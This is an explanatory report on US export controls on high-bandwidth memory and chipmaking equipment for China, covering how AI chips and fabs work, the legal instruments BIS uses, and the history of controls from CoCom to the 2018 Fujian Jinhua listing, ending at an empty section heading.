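# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment for China: from tolerated interdependence to restriction

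## AI memory, chipmaking tools and how export controls work

Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. Since December 2024, it has also limited sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls on the grounds that China wants advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it overtake the United States and its allies militarily. Critics reply that the controls deprive American and allied companies of a large market and give China a reason to build its own suppliers.

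Before 2018, the US government mostly allowed the trade and aimed only to keep China a couple of technological generations behind. How much the newer restrictions can achieve depends on how heavily AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, and on how few companies can make that memory or the equipment used to produce it.

### What is inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several chips. One or two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, sit in the middle, with several stacks of HBM next to them. The dies and stacks rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon with extremely fine wiring, which rests on a substrate that connects the package to the circuit board. According to Nvidia, its H100, which many comparisons use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can read it at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia says its current chip, Rubin, has 288 GB of the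 newest generation, HBM4, and can read it at 19.2 TB/s.

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, sits on separate chips some distance from the processor and communicates over fairly narrow channels. HBM uses the same kind of memory cell, but its advantage comes from having many more connections to the processor. Each stack has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in HBM4, and only an interposer has wiring fine enough to carry that many over such a short distance.

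ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports an August 2026 conference talk in which SK hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, described how it builds a stack. The company etches narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM and fills them with copper. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry signals up and down the finished stack, and an HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 of them. After adding the metal wiring, the company thins the wafer, works on its back side and cuts it into dies. It stacks up to 16 dies on a base die, which handles the traffic with the processor, and joins the layers with microscopic solder bumps. It tests each stack before it is mounted beside an expensive processor.

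Most of the difficulty lies in thinning and stacking the dies. An HBM4 package is 775 micrometres high, so in a stack of 16 dies plus the base, each layer and its gap get about 45 micrometres, less than the width of a typical human hair. Dies that thin warp, and copper can contaminate the silicon around it. Errors also compound. If a factory attached each of 12 dies correctly 99% of the time (a hypothetical figure), about 11 stacks in 100 would fail; at 95%, nearly half would. A company that can make decent DRAM may therefore still struggle to make HBM at a reasonable cost. For stacks of 20 dies or more, SK hynix expects to need hybrid bonding, which fuses copper directly to copper, without bumps, at over 200°C.

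HBM is built this way for speed. SK hynix lists the bandwidth of a stack, in GB per second, as 460 for HBM2E, 1,024 for HBM3E and 2,048 for HBM4.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary that argues for tighter controls, attributes half the production cost of an AI chip to HBM. It also explains that HBM is convenient to control because memory makers produce the stacks separately and a packaging plant joins them to the processor later, so HBM crosses borders as a product in its own right. A country that designs its own AI processors can still run short of memory for them. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best-known Chinese AI chip, needs eight stacks of HBM.

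Three companies make 97% of the world's HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. China's main DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is some years behind them. The three leaders have trouble meeting demand even without Chinese customers. The International Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage that began in 2025 to last through at least the end of 2027, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

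### Why memory speed limits AI

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, the chip has to read the weights out of memory, use each of them once, and then start over for the next token. It also reads a cache of notes on the conversation so far. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, writes the resulting lower limit on the time per token as

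time per token ≥ (W + K) / B

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of the cache and B the memory bandwidth, that is, the number of bytes the chip can read per second.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and store each in one byte. W is then 70 GB. For a short conversation K is small enough to ignore. An H100 reads 3.35 TB/s, so each token takes at least 70 / 3,350 of a second, and one user can get at most about 48 tokens a second. Give the same processor memory that runs at 1 TB/s and the ceiling drops to about 14. At Rubin's 19.2 TB/s it would be about 274. The arithmetic units do not come into the calculation at all. Storing each parameter in two bytes, the more traditional format, doubles the reading to 140 GB per token, *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) notes, and halves all of these speeds. (It would also take more than one H100 to hold the model.)

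Arithmetic speed does not limit token generation because the chip has far more arithmetic capacity than it needs. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) calculates that the H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. With two-byte weights, that is about one operation per byte, which leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

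Companies that serve models to the public do not accept that waste. They batch: the chip reads a weight once and applies it to the conversations of many users before moving on to the next weight. The cost of reading the weights then falls on all the users together. But each user has a separate cache, and batching does nothing for that. With N users the limit becomes

time per step ≥ (W + N × K) / B

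and each step yields N tokens, one per user. Patel and Singh calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 1.3 GB of cache for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. After loading 70 GB of weights, an H100 has room for seven such caches. Each of the seven users could get up to 42 tokens a second, and the chip would produce nearly 300 in total, six times its output for a single user. The thing that stops the operator from adding an eighth user is the amount of memory, not its speed. Rubin would on paper have room for more than 160. Long conversations are much harder to batch. At 128,000 tokens the cache for one user comes to 42.9 GB, which will not fit on the H100 beside the weights.

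HBM matters for its capacity as well as its bandwidth, and a chip with poor memory costs more per token no matter how many users share it. Memory speed matters less when a model reads a prompt, because the model processes all the tokens at once and uses each weight in thousands of calculations, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck. The same is true of much of training. Slow memory is therefore most limiting when models generate a lot of text, as they do when they reason at length or work as agents.

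The formula gives only a ceiling on speed, and real systems can fall well short of it. Chen ran a 7-billion-parameter model for one user on several Nvidia chips. The L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but produced tokens only about four times as fast. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer spends launching each small piece of work. That seems to be only part of the cause, since removing most of this overhead made the H100 just 1.26 times faster. A bigger model keeps the memory busy for longer at each step and would probably come closer to the ceiling, though Chen tested nothing above 8 billion parameters.

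The other reason is that software can use memory more efficiently. Engineers can store weights in fewer bits, as with the one-byte format in the example above. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, although the whole model must still fit in memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a way of compressing the cache that, according to Patel and Singh, makes it roughly ten times smaller than in the original design. These methods also help companies that have good memory, so they do not by themselves close a gap between two countries.

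Memory has become the scarcer resource in AI chips because it has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade, those rates would increase arithmetic speed more than a hundredfold and bandwidth about eightfold.

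### How a factory makes a chip

The logic die and the DRAM dies in an HBM stack are made from plain silicon wafers in a factory, or fab. The fab builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle each time. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film, and another machine adds a light-sensitive coating, the resist. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, an etching machine cuts that pattern into the film beneath, and a cleaning machine strips off the remaining resist. A polishing machine then flattens the surface for the next layer. At many points in the cycle, inspection machines check for defects and measure whether the layers line up. After dozens of rounds, the fab cuts the wafer into dies and sends them for packaging.

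*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, estimated that five companies hold 80 to 85% of the market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The same five led in 2025, when the whole market reached $136.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML alone took in $27.5 billion. For most chipmaking steps, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has calculated the share of worldwide revenue that went to each country's toolmakers in 2024.

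| Step | Leading companies | Share of revenue by country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
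| Cleaning | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | No separate figure |
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US) | US 60% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | No figure |
| Wafer-level tools for advanced packaging | Mainly US and Japanese companies | US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% |

The packaging row leaves out the machines that bond dies together, which are very important for HBM. The market-research firm Yole Group names EV Group of Austria, SUSS MicroTec of Germany and Tokyo Electron as the companies that gain from growth in packaging and bonding.

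South Korea dominates HBM but hardly appears in this table. The United States therefore needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking tools from China, and from South Korea to restrict memory. It depends most on other countries in lithography, where China is weakest, because no American company makes the leading machines.

Lithography sets the limit on how small a circuit can be. The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

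k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that engineers have managed to push down to around 0.3. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the best type use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, hence the name immersion lithography, which raises NA to 1.35. The formula gives about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and, in the standard model, an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. ASML is the only company in the world that sells EUV machines. It depends in turn on one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, for the optics, and has told its shareholders that it could not stay in business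 for long without them.

The names of chip generations, such as "7 nm", are industry labels that roughly track how densely a chip packs its transistors, and do not refer to any of these lengths.

A fab without EUV can still make features finer than 43 nm by multi-patterning. It splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer, each slightly offset from the last. Or it prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a film, and uses the film as the pattern for a set twice as dense. Every extra pass takes time on the lithography machine and requires more deposition and etching. It also adds a chance that the patterns will not line up, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. A fab can make much finer features this way if it can bear the higher cost. Sales of etching and deposition machines therefore matter to the controls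 as much as sales of lithography machines do, and American companies lead in both etching and deposition.

Multi-patterning also makes it harder for regulators to separate machines for advanced chips from machines for ordinary ones. The House Select Committee cites ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine that is useful for making 28 nm-generation chips, which go into cars and appliances, but can also help a fab reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Inspecting the machine would not reveal which kind of chip its owner intends to make.

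### The legal tools

US export controls usually require exporters to get a licence from BIS rather than banning sales outright. BIS may judge applications case by case or apply a presumption of denial, under which it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. This review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. When BIS restricted SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020, it chose a permissive policy and went on to grant licences for chipmaking tools.

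BIS can attach a licence requirement to the item, the end user or the end use. For item controls it keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product a code, a technical description and the destinations for which it needs a licence. Under a country-wide item control, such as the limits on HBM, the exporter only has to compare the product's specifications and destination with the list. But engineers can also see from the list which thresholds to stay under, and the Select Committee warns that companies can design around the technical parameters for tools.

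End-user controls restrict sales to particular customers. The best known is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them specified goods needs a licence, even for goods that other Chinese buyers can receive without one. The list does not stop Americans from buying from the companies on it. BIS began it in 1997 with organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction and has widened it greatly since. Its main weakness is that new companies can be set up faster than BIS can list them. The Select Committee found that between 2023 and 2024 Lam Research may have moved some sales from restricted Chinese customers to newer, unlisted companies that had taken over their role. The committee did not allege that any toolmaker had broken the law.

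End-use controls depend on what the customer will do with the goods. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send even otherwise unrestricted items to China if they know the items will be used to develop or produce advanced-node chips. The rules define these chips by technical thresholds, which cover roughly logic chips of the 16/14 nm generation and below, along with dense memory. Such a control can in principle restrict sales of the NXT:1980i to an advanced plant but not to a car-chip plant. Its effectiveness depends on how much the seller knows about what happens inside the customer's plant, which may be little once the machine is installed. BIS combined item and end-use controls in its 2022 rule so that each could cover some of the gaps in the other.

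The United States claims authority to control exports of anything in the country, anything of US origin anywhere, and foreign products with more than a small share of controlled American content. A machine built in Japan or a memory stack built in South Korea might meet none of these tests, but the foreign direct product rule extends US authority further. As BIS explains the version for the Entity List, a foreign-made item can come under US control if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Because chip factories everywhere use American tools, the second condition applies very widely. It allows the United States to regulate memory that a Korean company makes in Korea and sells in China.

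Authority over an item does not by itself mean that a licence is required. The exporter must still check the item's classification, destination, user and use, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended*, a law firm's note on changes that BIS made in 2022. The foreign direct product rule also varies in scope. The regulations contained eleven types of the rule in October 2026, according to TIMEWELL's *FDPR Foreign Direct Product Rule Expansion* (2026), a guide for Japanese exporters.

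BIS went further for chipmaking tools in its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. It claimed authority over specified foreign-made tools simply because they contain a chip made with American technology, as practically every complex machine does. If a company sells a specified type of etching machine to a restricted Chinese plant, and the machine's controller chip was made in a Taiwanese factory with American equipment, the sale falls under the American claim even if no other part of the machine has ever been in the United States. But BIS exempted companies in the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries with similar export controls, so Japanese law determines whether Tokyo Electron, for example, can make such a sale.

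The last tool applies to people. BIS requires "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before they ship, help to ship, install or service items they know will be used to make advanced-node chips in China. They need a licence even if the item has no American content. The restriction grew out of older rules that kept Americans from helping foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It matters for chips because the machines need steady maintenance by their makers, so losing American engineers can hurt a plant long after it has bought its equipment. The rule does not cover Dutch or Japanese engineers who are not US persons, and the Select Committee has urged BIS to restrict servicing by foreigners as well.

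## Before 2018: trade with China under light controls

Before 2018, American companies could sell China most kinds of chipmaking tools, as long as the tools were not the newest and the buyer did not seem to work for the military. They needed licences for the more advanced machines, and the Commerce Department approved most applications. US officials accepted that China's chip industry would improve as a result. Even keeping it a few years behind was hard, because European and Japanese companies sold similar equipment.

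### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they formed in 1949. Its members, 17 countries by the end, kept common lists of goods that none would sell to communist countries, including China, unless the others agreed to an exception. Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, explains that CoCom had no treaty and worked by consensus. In practice, this gave every member a veto over the others' sales, and the United States was the most likely to use it. Companies sometimes broke the rules. Mastanduno (2025) recalls that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines at a time when its submarines were becoming much quieter.

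After the Korean War began, CoCom restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, a policy known as the "China differential". *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how the policy was gradually relaxed. Members dropped it in 1957 but introduced a new version in the late 1960s, which covered 42 kinds of goods and aimed to hinder China's nuclear tests. In October 1968 the US delegation argued that no computer on the CoCom list should go to China, because computers could improve warheads and missile accuracy. Japan, Britain and France were eager to sell. President Nixon lifted the American embargo in 1971 as part of an opening to China, and by March 1975 computers were the only goods left in the differential. Gong argues that the allies competed for Chinese orders but also cooperated in loosening the rules so that they could fill those orders.

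By the 1980s the United States controlled exports to China less strictly than exports to the Soviet bloc. An undated options paper in the CIA's archive proposed a "red line", above which the government would normally refuse sales to China, and a "green line", below which it would treat China like any friendly country outside its alliances. Officials would usually approve sales that fell between the two lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade* put American high-tech sales to China at over $1 billion in 1984, up from $300 million a year earlier, and described a backlog of applications that threatened to overwhelm CoCom.

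The members closed CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much looser and targets no particular country. Under its *Initial Elements* (1996), members control the goods on a common list, but each state decides for itself whether to sell them. A state that approves a sale another member recently refused only has to report it within 60 days. In 1999 the United States proposed banning such sales, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the ban, according to Grimmett.

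In May 1998 the US government refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a Chinese research institute a machine for growing layers of compound semiconductors, which have uses in missiles and satellites. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron in Germany. The US government protested to the German government but no longer had a veto. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the case in *Export Controls* (2002), a study of China's chip industry. GAO concluded that the United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. The Defense Department objected that the other producing countries were always willing to discuss the matter, and GAO agreed that they would listen.

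### Two generations behind

The written rules on China were permissive. Officials approved applications unless the goods would make a "direct and significant contribution" to electronic or anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering, power projection or air superiority. They gave those applications a longer review or refused them. They could approve a sale even if it might help China develop its military.

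Officials also used a rule of thumb that was not in the regulations. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the government tried to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. Under this sliding scale, the limit advanced with the industry, so China could buy equipment that would have exceeded the limit a few years earlier. Motorola, for example, got licences to equip its plant in Tianjin for chips with 0.25-micron (250 nm) features, two generations behind the world's most advanced chips at the time, which had 0.13-micron (130 nm) features.

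When GAO described this practice in a draft report, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State replied that the United States had no such policy. Yet Commerce wrote in the same comments that it limited certain exports to two generations behind the state of the art and had sometimes approved more advanced equipment for Chinese subsidiaries wholly owned by American companies.

The United States also loosened its published thresholds over time. For lithography machines, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) lowered the feature-size threshold from 95 nm to 45 nm to match the state of the art. It also narrowed the wavelength test from light shorter than 245 nm to light shorter than 193 nm. Machines that used 193 nm light, the best DUV type, therefore no longer met the wavelength test and stayed on the control list only if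 they met the feature-size threshold. GAO noted that presidents also changed the performance threshold for computers from time to time. This approach lasted until September 2022, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, renounced it in a speech.

### The 2002 study

To find out how far behind China really was, GAO interviewed more than 170 people, visited plants in China and compared the smallest features that the best commercial plants in each country could make. It counted each standard step down in size, such as the one from 0.25 to 0.18 micron, as a generation. Features shrink by about 28% with each step, so the gap in generations is roughly

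log (China's feature size / US feature size) / log (1 / 0.72)

Applied to GAO's figures, the formula gives the last column of this table.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

China fell further behind until the mid-1990s and then made up more than five generations in about seven years. Foreign companies did much to help it catch up. Five of China's eight newest major plants were joint ventures with partners such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors paid for the other three.

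The Defense Department disputed the last row. It cited a November 2001 press release in which SMIC, then a new company, reported production at 0.25 micron, which would put China two generations behind. GAO replied that SMIC's managers had confirmed GAO's figure. But SMIC was not yet running at full capacity, and GAO was measuring what the best equipment in China could do rather than what Chinese factories usually made. About 87% of Chinese demand was for chips with features of 0.6 micron or more. The one-generation estimate was therefore generous to China, though the trend was real. GAO's follow-up report, *Export Controls* (2008), found the best Chinese plant making 65 nm chips while American companies made 45 nm ones, again a gap of about one generation. Only around 7% of the chips made in China came that close to the frontier.

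US licensing had done little to hold China back. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, the government approved 64.6% of licence applications for chipmaking equipment and denied only 0.4% by value. It could also return an application without a decision. Nobody had studied since 1987 whether China could get the same equipment elsewhere, and neither Commerce nor Defense had assessed the cumulative effect of years of sales on US security.

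GAO advised the departments to do the missing studies first and then write down a policy, but it neither endorsed the two-generation rule nor proposed a stricter one. For any technology that needed controlling, the departments should draw up new controls if control was possible and otherwise find other ways to protect US security. The departments rejected the advice. The State Department added that China would surely have obtained better equipment sooner without controls, but GAO declined to speculate about that. State had a point, since the figures show that China caught up under the controls but not how fast it would have done so without them.

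### The case for selling

Supporters of trade argued that foreign sales paid for American research, since toolmakers spend heavily on each new generation of machines and need many customers to recover the cost. *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*, a Heritage Foundation speech from the mid-1980s, warned that excessive control could damage US companies' ability to compete and innovate, which would hurt the country's technological position more than a slow leakage of technology. When GAO examined the argument, it found that license refusals had not seriously hurt the industry up to then. The concern was mostly about future sales. Applied Materials earned about 2% of its revenue in China in 2001 but expected China to provide 20% over the next decade.

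The companies had better evidence for their complaint that controls simply shifted sales to foreign suppliers. In 2001 SMIC cancelled an order with ETEC, a Californian company, because the licence was taking too long, and bought from Micronic of Sweden instead. Commerce later let ETEC sell SMIC an even more advanced machine. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a congressional commission in January 2002 that the government was failing to keep China two generations behind, while its controls still hampered American suppliers. But when GAO asked the toolmakers' trade association for examples of sales its members had lost to foreign rivals, it received six and could verify only two, involving Emcore and ETEC. The complaint also applies only to tools that a foreign rival could supply, which at the time meant most tools but not all.

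The broadest argument was a political one, that countries that profit from trading with each other have more to lose from a conflict. Nixon had used trade to signal goodwill, and President Clinton argued in 2000 that bringing China into the World Trade Organization would encourage it to open up. Gong finds some support for this in the computer sales of the 1970s, which drew China into the world economy and helped ease tensions. But China and the United States then also shared an adversary in the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from trade.

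### Doubts about the military

Critics worried most that the Chinese military would benefit. In January 2002 a deputy under secretary of defense testified that China was developing "pockets of excellence", such as long-range precision strike and air defence, and that a modern chip industry would help it make advanced radars. Chipmakers in Taiwan and China told GAO that they would produce as few as three wafers for one customer. A weapons programme could therefore order custom chips from an ordinary commercial plant, and foreign export controls would not apply to those chips.

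A two-generation lead did little to prevent this, because weapons use old chips. The F-22, the US Air Force's newest fighter, was still in testing and relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features. Chinese plants could already make chips at least four generations more advanced. But a weapon also needs its complex systems to work together, and the defence experts GAO consulted said that China's arms industry had trouble achieving this.

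On the day of the testimony, the same Defense Department official signed a letter objecting that GAO had shown no evidence that the equipment sales had helped Chinese weapons. The letter was consistent with the testimony, which was mostly about what might happen later. It pointed out that licences barred Chinese plants from using American tools to make controlled chips, and that nobody had caught a plant breaking the conditions. GAO replied that US officials in China had not inspected any chipmaking equipment in five years, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspections could take place. The State Department added that no licensed sale had made a significant contribution to China's military. GAO accepted this for any single machine but thought that the machines together had strengthened the industry the military drew on.

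In 2004 the US and Chinese governments agreed on terms for more inspections. GAO reported that about 62% of the 1,466 licences Commerce approved for chipmaking equipment and materials between fiscal years 2002 and 2007 required a check after shipment. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks officials had carried out.

### Trusted customers: the validated end-user programme

In June 2007 BIS issued a rule that, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007), aimed to increase trade with civilian buyers and tighten limits on anything that could help China modernise its military. BIS began to require licences for 31 kinds of goods going to military users in China. It had first proposed 47, but cut the list partly because China could get some of the goods elsewhere.

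BIS (2007) created the validated end-user programme for civilian buyers. The government would vet a Chinese company once, and American suppliers could then ship it specified goods without a licence for each sale. Commerce examined the company's ownership, its record with earlier licences and any intelligence on it. A committee from several departments had to approve each company unanimously but could remove one by majority vote. The company promised to use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records and accept visits from US officials.

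SMIC and Hua Hong NEC, another contract chipmaker, were among the first five companies approved that October. Barnes Richardson's *BIS Announces Approval of Five Chinese Companies for VEU Program* (2007) lists the others as Applied Materials' Chinese business, National Semiconductor and a joint venture that included Boeing. FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status* reported that the five had imported $54.3 million of American goods under licence in 2006, about 18% of all licensed US exports to China. Licensed exports to China therefore totalled only about $300 million that year, which suggests how light the controls were.

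By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under the programme. Inspections were a bigger problem. China's commerce ministry had forbidden Chinese companies to host foreign inspectors without its permission, and GAO advised Commerce to suspend the programme until the two governments agreed on visits. Commerce refused, arguing that the 2004 agreement already allowed such visits. SMIC stayed in the programme until December 2016 and left at its own request, according to BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). In 2025 BIS withdrew the status from the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix.

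### The etching tools that China could make itself

By 2015 Chinese competitors, too, could undercut a US export control. One such control covered plasma dry etching machines, which etch with ionised gas and had been on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list since 2000. In July 2014 SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, told BIS that China was making so many comparable machines that the control no longer worked.

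US law allowed companies to challenge a control on these grounds, and this time BIS did the kind of study GAO had found missing in 2002. Its staff visited a Chinese manufacturer of the machines and a chip plant that used one. In a notice in the Federal Register (2015), the under secretary concluded that China could get enough machines of comparable quality from a Chinese source to make the control ineffective. BIS proposed that Wassenaar drop the machines from its list. In May it let American companies ship them to civilian users in China without individual licences.

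The finding applied only to etching machines with the capabilities described in that entry on the list. GAO found in 2008 that China had no domestic source of advanced lithography machines, so the same reasoning could not have justified lifting controls on them. But the decision confirmed that China could learn to make a controlled tool while buying others from abroad.

China was also still buying US equipment for its own toolmakers. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), one of the two leading Chinese toolmakers GAO had named in 2008, was a validated end-user. In October 2015, BIS's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* expanded the list of goods AMEC could receive without a licence to include the type of machine Emcore had not been allowed to sell in 1998.

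### China's plans to replace its suppliers

American companies counted on China remaining a customer, though China openly wanted to supply itself. GAO traced that goal to the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995. In the 2010s, China committed more money and set more precise targets. In June 2014 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to bring the country's chip industry up to the leading international level by 2030. A state investment fund set up that autumn raised about 139 billion yuan, or more than $20 billion, in its first round. Made in China 2025, a wider plan for ten industries, followed in May 2015. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025.

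China's plans to build up its own toolmakers weakened the case for selling to it. If the plans succeeded, American toolmakers would lose much of the Chinese market even if Washington approved every sale, and the revenue that was supposed to keep them ahead would go to subsidised competitors. China would also have less to lose from a break with its foreign suppliers. In January 2017 President Obama's council of science advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy threatened both the American chip industry and national security, but its main advice was still for the United States to innovate faster.

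## 2018 to 2021: restrictions on single companies

The Trump administration, which took office that same month, did more than push for faster innovation. From 2018 it began to cut individual Chinese chip companies off from foreign suppliers, first the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and later Huawei and SMIC. It also persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. Other Chinese plants could mostly keep buying American tools.

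### The Export Control Reform Act

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, and BIS has since issued its rules under that law. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), controls should preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States and strengthen the industries that supply its armed forces. Congress also declared that national security requires the country to keep its lead in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Officials applying the older rules on China had asked whether a sale would help particular military capabilities, such as anti-submarine warfare. The new wording let them treat a lead in a civilian technology as a security interest in its own right.

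Congress allowed BIS to use controls only after fully considering their economic impact, and required it to keep checking that they do not damage American companies' ability to compete abroad. It also advised BIS to limit controls imposed by the United States alone, because these work less well when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere. Supporters and opponents of the later chip controls can both cite the Act.

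The president must also regularly search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but missing from existing controls. According to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, this duty came out of a debate over foreign investment in American companies and largely wrote an existing BIS procedure into law. In the cases that followed, officials relied mainly on the Entity List and diplomacy and did not need this search.

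### Fujian Jinhua loses its suppliers

In October 2018, Fujian Jinhua was months away from full production at a new DRAM plant in south-eastern China. The plant cost $6 billion and had a planned output of 60,000 wafers a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *The chip maker caught in US assault on China’s tech ambitions*. President Xi Jinping had promoted the company as one of three future champions of Chinese chipmaking.

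BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List on October 30, with a presumption of denial for everything under US export control. In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), the Department of Commerce argued that Jinhua's new plant, which probably used American technology, threatened the long-term survival of US memory makers, and that US military systems depend on those companies' chips. It did not accuse Jinhua of supplying the Chinese military. Officials feared that Jinhua would flood the market with cheap memory and drive American producers out of business, according to Lawder's *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (2018).

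Engineers from the foreign toolmakers had been working in Jinhua's factory. Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the ban, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), and Lam Research and KLA recalled theirs. ASML, though Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second line. BusinessDay reported that Jinhua would have to stop production by March 2019 because it was running out of imported materials.

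McGuire (2025), a former US official who favours tighter controls, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that the listing nearly put Jinhua out of business. The loss of tools was one cause, but Jinhua also lost the help of UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that had been developing the memory with it and was its co-defendant in an American criminal case over the same technology. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that UMC dissolved its development team and that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua went home.

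In that case the Justice Department accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron. A federal judge acquitted the company in February 2024, finding that prosecutors had not proved the theft, according to the South China Morning Post. By then Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years. BIS can list a company without proof of a crime if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to US interests.

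Jinhua survived by changing its business. Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* cites a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers were helping to refit the plant for logic chips, and in 2025 DIGITIMES described active production lines there. Stopping Jinhua did not keep China out of the memory business. BIS had left CXMT, another Chinese DRAM maker, off the list, and by the second quarter of 2026 CXMT had 10% of the world DRAM market, according to Zhang's *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

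### The EUV machine that SMIC ordered

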